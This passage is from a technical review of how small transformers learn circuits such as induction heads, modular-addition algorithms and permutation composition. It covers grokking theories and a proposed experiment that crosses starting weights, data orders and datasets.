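If an experimenter swaps the two labels, lookup gives 25 and recall gives 24. With this test, Singh and colleagues found that lookup dominated at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and recall gradually took over. The second-layer heads stayed nearly the same during this change, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token.

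The strategies therefore compete for the first layer and share the second. To test whether sharing helps lookup form, Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with random labels, a task that only lookup can solve. The network got stuck on a long plateau. When they supplied the second layer and output weights from a finished network that used recall, lookup formed quickly. So lookup forms more easily when it isn't the only strategy that works.

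But that finished network had used lookup earlier, which might have shaped its second layer. For a stricter test, they trained another network on data that only recall can solve, saved its weights at different times, and supplied those weights instead. Lookup formed when the weights came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier weights did not help, and neither did later ones, probably because they had become too specialized in recall.

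Recall helps lookup form much more than lookup helps recall. When Singh and colleagues kept lookup from forming by preventing every first-layer head from attending to the previous token, recall still developed almost as usual. This asymmetry is close to what we should see if the stepwise explanation is right.

The recall-only experiment still doesn't prove that the second layer first formed through recall in the ordinary run. Lookup was already near its peak in the ordinary run at about 3 million sequences, whereas the recall-only network needed about 10 million to develop a useful second layer. The two runs used different data, so their times aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the second layer in the ordinary run formed through both strategies together.

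Competition between recall and lookup explains why lookup later disappears. When Singh and colleagues took recall-only networks from late in training and switched them to data that allowed both strategies, lookup never appeared. Their mathematical model of the competition predicts that lookup should last if it is faster to learn and works just as well in the long run. Lookup normally has to match two different pictures of the same character, so to test this they made the pictures identical. Lookup then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

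*A test of the lottery-ticket explanation*

Singh and colleagues also considered whether lookup forms only because the starting weights happen to be close to it. In their main run, three of the eight first-layer heads provided the previous-token attention. When they switched those heads off at the peak of lookup, lookup disappeared. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the three heads off throughout. Lookup still formed, only slightly later, which they count as evidence against the lottery-ticket idea.

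The result is evidence against the claim that lookup needed those particular heads, but much weaker evidence against lottery tickets in general, because the other five heads also had random starting weights. If someone removes the winning ticket, the next best one can win. In the two-circuit model, removing the circuit that starts at 0.02 leaves the one that starts at 0.01, which takes about twice as long to succeed. The short delay in the real network suggests that the remaining heads had nearly as good a start, or that any head can learn the role.

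### Suppressing a grammatical pattern in BERT

An intervention can reveal a dependence that chance variation between runs hides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads learn to connect grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". This pattern appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, as the loss began to fall steeply, and the model's grammar then improved.

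Across 25 finished versions of BERT, however, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the loss or with grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the pattern during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention that any head gives between two grammatically related words, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. In the grammar test, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from two similar ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself", so guessing gives 50%. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

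| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training damaged the model's grammatical ability, and further training did not repair the damage. On GLUE, a broader set of language tasks, the suppressed model almost caught up with ordinary BERT, averaging 0.73 against 0.74 after 300,000 steps. So grammar depended on the pattern more than other abilities did. Promoting the pattern helped early in training but led to the highest loss of all.

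The penalty may also have affected something other than the attention pattern. Grammatically related words are often the most informative, so a network that can't attend to them loses information as well as structure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could affect a closely associated factor, but point out that the improvement in grammar still followed the attention pattern when they shifted its timing. This makes an unrelated side effect less likely.

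### The same push at different times

The timing of an intervention can reverse its effect. When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress grammatical attention, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, well before the usual steep fall. They attribute this to a competing strategy that relies more on distant words. When they lifted the penalty before that strategy emerged, the grammatical pattern formed sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited until after it emerged, grammatical attention never rose suddenly. Lifting the penalty while the competing strategy was forming produced the worst models.

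*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found a similar dependence on timing for induction heads. Its experiments gave extra weight to tokens that an induction head could predict, during short periods of training. Early in training, this delayed the induction head or prevented it from forming. Somewhat later it had little effect, and between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or 5,000 and 5,500, it made the head form faster.

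The late speed-up is unsurprising, because the extra weight strengthened a circuit that was already developing. If a weak induction circuit had been growing since the first step, the extra weight should have helped early in training too. The early harm suggests that the network had to learn something else first, as the stepwise explanation predicts, though the extra weight may also have strengthened a competing way to predict the same tokens.

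### Networks that ordinary training never visits

Clamping part of a network during training can lead it to learn a solution that it wouldn't learn otherwise. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* clamped one second-layer head at various mixtures of attention to the correct and incorrect labels. The plateau in the loss disappeared when the head attended only to the correct label, as expected, but also when it attended only to the incorrect one. In the second case, the network copied both labels and then subtracted the incorrect label that the clamped head had found. This solution did not emerge in ordinary training with more than two possible labels. The disappearance of the plateau therefore doesn't prove that the clamped part belongs to the circuit the network would have learned without clamping.

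Clamping can also change more than intended. When the researchers forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. When they supplied the complete previous-token head, they kept its output separate from the original token vectors, whereas an ordinary network has to learn to separate the two. They note that this made the task somewhat easier, so the sharper drop in that run may overstate how much the lack of that head had slowed training.

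When an experimenter blocks part of a circuit, other parts can take over its role. In Singh and colleagues' network, switching off three previous-token heads barely delayed lookup, but blocking previous-token attention in all eight heads prevented it. Lookup therefore needed such attention, though the first result alone might suggest otherwise. To test whether a circuit needs a role, an experimenter has to block that role everywhere it could develop.

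Experiments can also change the training signal instead of the activations. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) computed the loss only on tokens in natural text that an induction head could not predict. This suppresses copying throughout the network and can show which other abilities develop without it. But it also removes the reward for completing an induction circuit, so it can't show which of the circuit's parts would normally form first.

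## How earlier disputes between explanations were settled

Researchers have disagreed before about what happens inside small networks trained on a single task. Three of these disputes concerned modular addition or a closely related task. They ended in different ways, which gives some idea of how the disagreement about learning could end.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found the clock, because it adds two angles, as a clock hand does when it moves three hours past ten o'clock. Some of their networks seemed to use a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

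Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply values from one input by values from the other. The pizza only averages the two vectors, so the result lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

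All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own two opposite slices of the circle. The MLP layer works out which slices the average falls in. How far the average lies from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and this adds a factor to the score for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

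On an ordinary 12-hour circle, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 0 + 6 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 6 from a sum of 8. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

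"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors, so both responses are the same, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the distance between the two numbers determines the score.

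| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, even attention | 99% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 33% | 0.85 |

The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention was a mixture of even and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The switch was sharp but continuous, which suggests that some networks in between use both algorithms, the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

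#### A conjecture that combines two explanations of learning

The pizza network had six circles. Using only three of them gave 99.7% accuracy. Using only the other three gave 16.7%, but those three did best on the input pairs where their partners did worst.

Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the three main circles started as lottery tickets, that the helpers formed to make up for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later made the helpers unimportant. If they are right, lottery-ticket selection explains the main circles, and stepwise formation explains the helpers, which became useful only because of those weaknesses. Researchers could test the conjecture by using training checkpoints to see whether the helpers begin to grow only after the main circles they support are partly working.

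### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

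This doesn't work for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version instead. Neurons with one frequency respond when the answer is in a certain group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with another frequency respond to a different group, and the right answer is the number that belongs to every group.

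To test this description, they replaced each first-layer neuron with a fitted sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. Networks of both designs, and networks without attention, generally stayed accurate. The theory also implies that the number of frequencies need only grow in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search method with different data structures. The programs' machine code can differ a lot. Similarly, the two circuits could differ but still implement the same algorithm when it is described more abstractly.

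*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, makes the stronger claim that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. The team examined a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the values entering the MLP neurons one frequency at a time. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts.

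They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the two attention designs differed by about 0.02 from each other and each by about 0.1 from networks that simply add the two vectors. Networks that received the two vectors side by side learned a torus instead, which becomes the disc when flattened in a particular way.

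This is good evidence that both kinds of network begin the calculation in nearly the same way, but it doesn't by itself explain why the scores in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks depended so much more on distance than those in the other. That difference could arise in the MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues checked what that layer does by listing its outputs for every input, without working out how the layer computes them.

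Whether there are two mechanisms therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Explanations of learning can have the same problem. Two training runs may both fit the description "a weak circuit grew" even if the circuit was weak because of the starting weights in one run and because of noise in the other.

### Networks that combine permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a permutation too. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine them has to handle 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, so researchers hoped the algorithm for modular addition would carry over to permutations.

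In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that a network trained to compose two permutations represents each one as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Modular addition is then a special case, since multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup for permutations of five and six objects and concluded instead that the neurons respond to cosets. Here, cosets are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in place 1 to place 5.

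One of their examples is a neuron that helps check for this property. Suppose one permutation moves the object from place 1 to place $p$, and the other moves whatever is in place $q$ to place 5. Together they move the object from 1 to 5 only if $p = q$. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on $p$, and the second contributes the opposite number for $q$. The two contributions cancel exactly when $p = q$. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with reversed signs becomes active, and the network can rule out every answer that moves the object from 1 to 5. The 25 possible checks of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

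Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with experiments that changed the network's activations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later ran the same experiments on a network for which they knew the account couldn't hold, and the results again favoured the account. Passing these experiments was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have counted against it.

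#### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. A tetrahedron illustrates this structure for permutations of four objects. Each rearrangement of its four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the whole shape. The matrices for these movements appear in Chughtai and colleagues' account. All the movements that take one particular corner to another form a coset, as in Stander and colleagues' account. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions.

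The networks' weights contained sets of vectors arranged like these corners. Each neuron handles a pair of corners, so a complete circuit for five corners needs at least 25 neurons. The number of neurons required explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of these permutations much more often than another four-dimensional one, which had puzzled researchers. The common one needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

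Wu and colleagues showed that the neurons fit both earlier accounts, and also described how the neurons work together, which neither account had done. The two accounts still don't mean the same thing, because a neuron can fit either one without fitting the other.

#### Testing an explanation with a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove how accurate a network is. Anyone can find a network's accuracy by trying every input, but a good explanation should offer a faster way. Their method has four steps:

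1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong one in the idealized network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of these.

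For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce the lead by at most 3, the network is certainly right. If they can reduce it by as much as 6, the proof fails for that pair, although the network may still be right. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy too low, but never too high.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, all of which got every pair right:

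| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported here |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The method guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the other half, so the average for the unified account is not typical of either half. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as a circuit that lacked some of the pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all the networks fit both earlier descriptions of single neurons.

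The coset account could still be right despite its guarantee of 0%, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it leaves open. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account either, because it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

A proof of this kind is about a finished network, so it can't show how the circuit formed. The closest equivalent for learning is an experiment in which Musat and colleagues retrained a network restricted to four directions. Like the proof, it tested whether a simplified account could stand in for the real process, but it gave no guarantee.

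### Theories of grokking

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) builds on Nanda and colleagues' view that a network ends up using the general solution because it is simpler. It makes this view more precise by defining an efficient circuit as one that produces large scores with small weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits. On this account, grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but the network learns it more slowly.

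Whether memorization or a general circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Memorizing another example takes more weight, whereas a general circuit already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorization needs one unit of weight per 100 examples and the general circuit always needs 10 units. Memorization is then more efficient with 500 examples, where it needs 5 units, but less efficient with 3,000, where it needs 30. The two need equal weight at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

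The first experiment tested the assumption about how large the weights must be to reach given scores. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that used the general circuit did not.

The theory also led them to two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has already generalized should return to memorization if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued on smaller subsets. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted.
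- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least six showed this clearly. One reached 83%.

Ungrokking is a better test of the theory than semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking, since one circuit could have dominated completely. Failing to find semi-grokking in any of the 200 networks would therefore not have refuted the theory.

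#### What the rival theories predict

A successful prediction favours a theory over its rivals only if they predict something else. In an online reply to a reader, one of the paper's authors went through the alternatives, and so was defending a theory of their own after the results were known. This is how that author judged them:

| Theory of grokking | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Good representations are hard to learn | Predicts against it | No prediction |
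| The starting weights are too large | No prediction | No prediction, or against it in a strong version |
| Spikes in the loss cause it | No prediction | No prediction |
| Random walk that can't leave the general solution | Predicts against it | Predicts against it |
| Random walk that can leave it | Should happen even with unchanged data | Not discussed |

One argument against Millidge's random-walk proposal is that it can't explain when ungrokking happens. If the walk can't leave the general solution, ungrokking shouldn't happen at all, yet it does. If the walk can leave, networks should eventually ungrok without any change in the data, but they didn't, even when training lasted much longer than grokking had taken.

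This argument does not account for the possibility that the walk spends most of its time wherever there are the most solutions. Suppose that memorizing each example restricts one weight to a tenth of its range, and that the general solution restricts 1,000 weights in the same way, however many examples there are. With 1,100 examples, the general solution occupies $10^{100}$ times as much space as memorization, so a random walk would practically never leave it. With 900 examples, the ratio is reversed, and the walk would almost certainly end up at memorization. This version of random search therefore predicts ungrokking when the data shrink past a sharp threshold, and none while the data stay the same.

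Ungrokking rules out some random-walk theories but not all. Barak and colleagues' repeated runs on sparse parity are better evidence against a random walk.

#### What efficiency leaves unexplained

Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, since grokking can also occur without it. They suspect that some other pressure towards efficient circuits acts in those cases. In the online dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry broadly accept the efficiency account for modular addition. But Dmitry reports that well-designed networks often generalize immediately without weight decay, and that the optimizer and learning rate matter a great deal.

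Kaarel also asks whether the general circuit is in the weights from the beginning, "lottery-ticket-style", and grows throughout training, or whether training moves at random until it finds a tiny version of the circuit. The efficiency theory doesn't settle this disagreement between lottery-ticket selection and random search, because it is about which circuit the network ends up relying on, not how a circuit first appears. In the simulation Varma and colleagues use to illustrate the theory, both circuits exist from the start as fixed tables of answers, and training only adjusts how strongly the network uses them.

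### How the dispute about learning could end

Nanda and colleagues' suspicion would be right if all three processes are present, as the clock and pizza algorithms may both be in a hybrid network. But the hybrid would be easier to recognize because it would run the two algorithms on separate circles, so a researcher could remove one circle and examine what remains. The three processes would all have acted on the same pair of heads and don't leave separate parts in the finished network, so researchers would have to separate their effects by changing the training.

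Some of the explanations could also turn out to describe the same process. Random search and stepwise formation do if the search keeps each of many useful stages. Wu and colleagues could combine the matrices and the cosets because the same neuron can fit both descriptions. Lottery-ticket selection and random search are harder to merge, because a head's first tendency to attend to the previous token can't have come entirely from the starting weights and also entirely from later noise.

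New predictions are most useful for testing the strong versions of the explanations. For example, the strong versions of lottery-ticket selection and random search would both fail if the winning heads depended on both the starting weights and the data order. But as with the random-walk theories of grokking, such a test works only if the explanations make predictions precise enough for the results to contradict.

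## One experiment that would test all three explanations together

No published study of a single behaviour appears to have varied all three of the starting weights, the data order and the usefulness of a single part. A few have crossed two of these factors, trying every choice of one with every choice of the other. Their results show what an experiment on all three would need.

### Crossed experiments so far

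Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT further on short language tasks. For each of three tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the last layer with 25 data orders, giving 625 runs. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 across all runs. It was still 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order.

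Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so fixing the starting weights removed only about 10% of the variance, and fixing the data order about 6%. Most of the rest depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order, or on some other source of randomness. Dodge and colleagues ran each combination once, so their data can't separate these two possibilities.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained a small transformer from start to finish with every combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. They then fine-tuned each network on a geometry task and measured how well it generalized. The starting weights from the best original seed averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged only 0.18 with other starting weights. The best new combination scored 0.36,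 higher than the two seeds it came from, which had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

Yang and Park take this as evidence that the two factors interact. But they also ran each combination only once, and tiny rounding differences that changed each run at random would produce much the same scores.

Rounding differences can matter that much. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained the language model Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order, but on 8 processors instead of 32. They found that training passed a preference between the copy and the original only about as well as between models that share starting weights but not data order.

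Tang and colleagues also found a fault in models that researchers use to study this question. Van der Wal and colleagues had released versions of Pythia-160M that were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights. In the released files, the weights differ from the original's at step 0 but are identical to them at step 1. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used such models and suggested that data order may cause somewhat more variation than starting weights, which is the result we should expect if the starting weights never varied.

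Edelman and colleagues removed an early use for copying, but they didn't test this change across combinations of starting weights and data orders. Their result therefore doesn't show whether an early use for copying makes the starting weights matter less.

### A task with and without a useful first step

The proposed experiment is to train a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers. The model can build an induction head from any two of its layers, so there are three candidate pairs, few enough to track them all.

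Each training sequence contains 50 different tokens in random order, then a copy of six neighbouring tokens from a random place among the 50. Nothing predicts the first of the six, so the loss counts only the other five. The place is random because, if the network always had to repeat all 50 tokens from the beginning, one head could attend a fixed number of positions back and the network wouldn't need an induction circuit.

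The network can represent 100 tokens, and there are two datasets:

- **Helpful context.** Each sequence draws its 50 tokens afresh from all 100. Favouring tokens that are in the context halves the number of candidates and lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.
- **Uninformative context.** Every sequence uses the same 50-token vocabulary, and each token appears once before the copy. A token's presence in the context therefore tells the network nothing. The network can learn to ignore the 50 unused tokens, but it needs no attention for that.

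The same network can take either dataset as input, so the experimenter can use the same starting weights for both. The sequences also have the same length, which matters because the theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* predicts that formation time grows with the square of the context length.

Even in the uninformative dataset, the network can rule out tokens it has already repeated. With a six-token copy, this lowers the loss by less than 0.1 nats, provided that all positions are about equally likely to be copied. (A copy that reaches the end of the passage can continue from its beginning, with the loss skipping that one step.) If the sequence repeated all 50 tokens, ruling out repeated tokens would lower the loss by 0.94 nats on average. That is more than the first step the dataset is meant to remove, and it would reward the network for lowering the scores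 of tokens it had seen twice, which is the opposite of copying.

The experiment has 800 runs, one for each combination of 20 sets of starting weights, 20 data orders and two datasets. Each data order is a different shuffle of one fixed pool of sequences, and a run uses every sequence once. Drawing new sequences for every seed would change the examples as well as their order.

### What to record

The experimenter should define three measurements before the first run.

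The winner is the circuit with the lowest loss when evaluated on its own after training, as in the three-layer experiment by Musat and colleagues. If two circuits have nearly equal losses, the run counts as shared.

The formation time is the first step at which the loss on the copied tokens falls below 1.96 nats, half the loss from guessing among 50 tokens. This definition depends only on the behaviour, so the experimenter can apply it without knowing which circuit produces it.

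To find the order in which the parts form, the experimenter measures seven strengths: looking back in layers 1 and 2, copying from layers 2 and 3, and the match in each of the three circuits. The strength of a match is how much attention the later head would give the right position if it could read only the earlier head's records. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that copying emerges first, then matching, then looking back in its simplified model with all strengths starting at zero, but random starting weights could change that order.

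Measuring the strengths of seven directions of learning may not be enough, because a three-layer network has 100 possible directions (4 + 16 + 64 + 16) by Musat and colleagues' method of counting. Saving the weights would let researchers check the other 93 later.

The checkpoints also need to be close together. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* first tried the public Pythia checkpoints, then trained its own small model and saved it more often to capture how induction heads form. A network with vectors of 128 entries would have about 230,000 weights. Saving it at every step up to 200, then every 20 steps up to 10,000, would take about half a terabyte for all 800 runs.

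### Splitting the variation in formation time

For each dataset, the analysis writes the formation time of the run with starting weights $i$ and data order $j$ as

$$t_{ij} = \mu + w_i + d_j + x_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all runs, $w_i$ is how much later than average the circuit forms with starting weights $i$, and $d_j$ is the same for data order $j$. The remainder $x_{ij}$ is the interaction, the part of the delay specific to that combination of weights and data order.

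Suppose, with invented numbers, that formation times have a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, and that 55% of their variance comes from starting weights, 10% from data order and 35% from the interaction between the two. The difference in formation time would then have a standard deviation of 1,414 steps for two unrelated runs and 949 steps for two runs with the same starting weights. Starting weights would be the largest single source of variation, but knowing them would still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one run.

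The remainder $x_{ij}$ would also contain any effect of rounding. To measure this effect, the experimenter could repeat 40 of the combinations after changing one weight by a millionth. If differences between the repeats accounted for 20% of the variance, the true interaction would account for 15%, not 35%.

The shares should be reported with the spread of formation times in training steps, because accounting for 55% of a very small variation explains little. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), formation times differed little across three seeds in each of six settings and varied mostly with batch size and context length.

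Data order may also have only a small effect on timing. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that contributed most to building induction heads were spread evenly over training. When researchers moved such examples into the period in which the heads formed, examples from early, middle and late training all worked better than random ones. Data order could matter more for which head wins, which this result doesn't address.

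### Why the shares don't divide the credit

Most researchers would vary one factor at a time, which counts the interaction between the factors twice. In the invented case, varying only the starting weights would produce 90% of the full variance (55% from the weights alone plus 35% from the interaction). Varying only the data order would produce 45% (10% from the order alone plus the same 35%). The two results add up to 135%.

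This happens in real networks too. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Varying only the starting weights therefore produced 86% of the variance seen when both seeds varied, and varying only the data order produced 77%, which adds up to 163%. These figures are very uncertain because each condition had only five runs, but an interaction between the two seeds would produce a sum far above 100%.

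Nothing in the network corresponds to an equal split of the interaction between starting weights and data order, though such a split would make the shares add up, with 72.5% of the credit going to starting weights and 27.5% to data order. If certain starting weights lead to a circuit forming late only when certain examples come early, the delay depends on the combination, so neither factor caused half of it.

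The size of the interaction can also depend on the unit of measurement. Take four invented formation times:

| | Favourable data order | Unfavourable data order |
|---|---|---|
| Strong start | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Weak start | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps |

The unfavourable data order adds 1,000 steps with the strong start and 4,000 with the weak one, so the factors interact, and the interaction accounts for 8% of the variance in steps. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction disappears because the unfavourable order doubles the time with either start. The starting weights then account for 80% of the variance and the data order for 20%.

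Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If start A learned the behaviour faster than start B with one data order and slower with another, the same would be true on a logarithmic scale. Such reversals would be the most convincing sign that starting weights and chance during training interact.

Finally, the shares depend on how much each factor varied. Larger batches would weaken the effect of data order and raise the share of the starting weights, even if the effect of the starting weights stayed the same. A result of 55% would therefore apply to these runs, not to induction heads in general.

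### Which circuit wins

The analysis compares pairs of runs because the winner is one of three circuits rather than a number. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that runs with the same starting weights have the same winner 90% of the time. If all three circuits win equally often, unrelated runs have the same winner 33% of the time, so the starting weights clearly matter. But if one circuit wins 80% of all runs and the others win 10% each, unrelated runs have the same winner 66% of the time, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence that the starting weights matter.

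Different patterns could also produce 90% agreement. Each start might produce one particular circuit in about 95% of its runs. Or 16 of the 20 starts might each produce the same circuit every time, while the other four split evenly between two circuits. Data order would then determine the winning circuit for only those four starts. The sharp boundaries that Musat and colleagues found between winning circuits make such a split plausible, so the experimenter should report the agreement for each start separately.

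### What would count for or against each explanation

This design adds two tests to the earlier predictions about new starting weights and new data orders. One uses a score calculated before training, such as how fast each circuit would grow at the first step if the batch contained the whole dataset. If lottery-ticket selection alone determined which circuit wins, the score should predict the winner. If random search alone determined it, no such score would predict the winner, and runs with the same starting weights would be no more alike than unrelated runs.

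The other test is to train on the uninformative dataset. If stepwise formation alone explained the circuit, the circuit should fail to form there, unless some other part of it is useful early.

Nanda and colleagues' suspicion would need several results from the same set of runs:

- The score identifies the winner for most starts, but some starts have different winners with different data orders.
- Copying leads in the helpful dataset.
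- The circuit forms later in the uninformative dataset, and its formation time depends more on the starting weights there.

In the earlier growth equations, an early use for copying can make up for a missing fragment in the starting weights. Uninformative context removes that use, so formation time should depend more on the starting weights. In the invented example, the starting weights alone give formation times a standard deviation of 742 steps. If uninformative context raised this to 2,000 steps, it would suggest that a useful first step normally compensates for a poor start.

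The circuit could well form just as fast with uninformative context instead, or faster, as in Edelman and colleagues' experiment. That would mean early copying is not a necessary step. Starting weights and data order could still both matter, but that would support only two of the three explanations.

### When the winner becomes fixed

The main experiment would show that data order changes some winners, but not at what point in training this happens. To find that point, the experimenter could take the four starts with divided outcomes and copy one run of each at steps 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Training 20 copies from each point with new data orders would add 400 runs. Each copy needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. In the faulty models that Tang and colleagues examined, the averages still contained a gradient from the weights that had been replaced.

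Suppose copies made at step 50 agree on the winner 55% of the time and copies made at step 200 agree 95% of the time, while the loss is still flat at both steps. Chance would then have decided the winner within the first 200 steps, the period that Nanda found hard to judge. The checkpoints would show whether the eventual winner was already ahead at step 0 or overtook its rivals during those steps.

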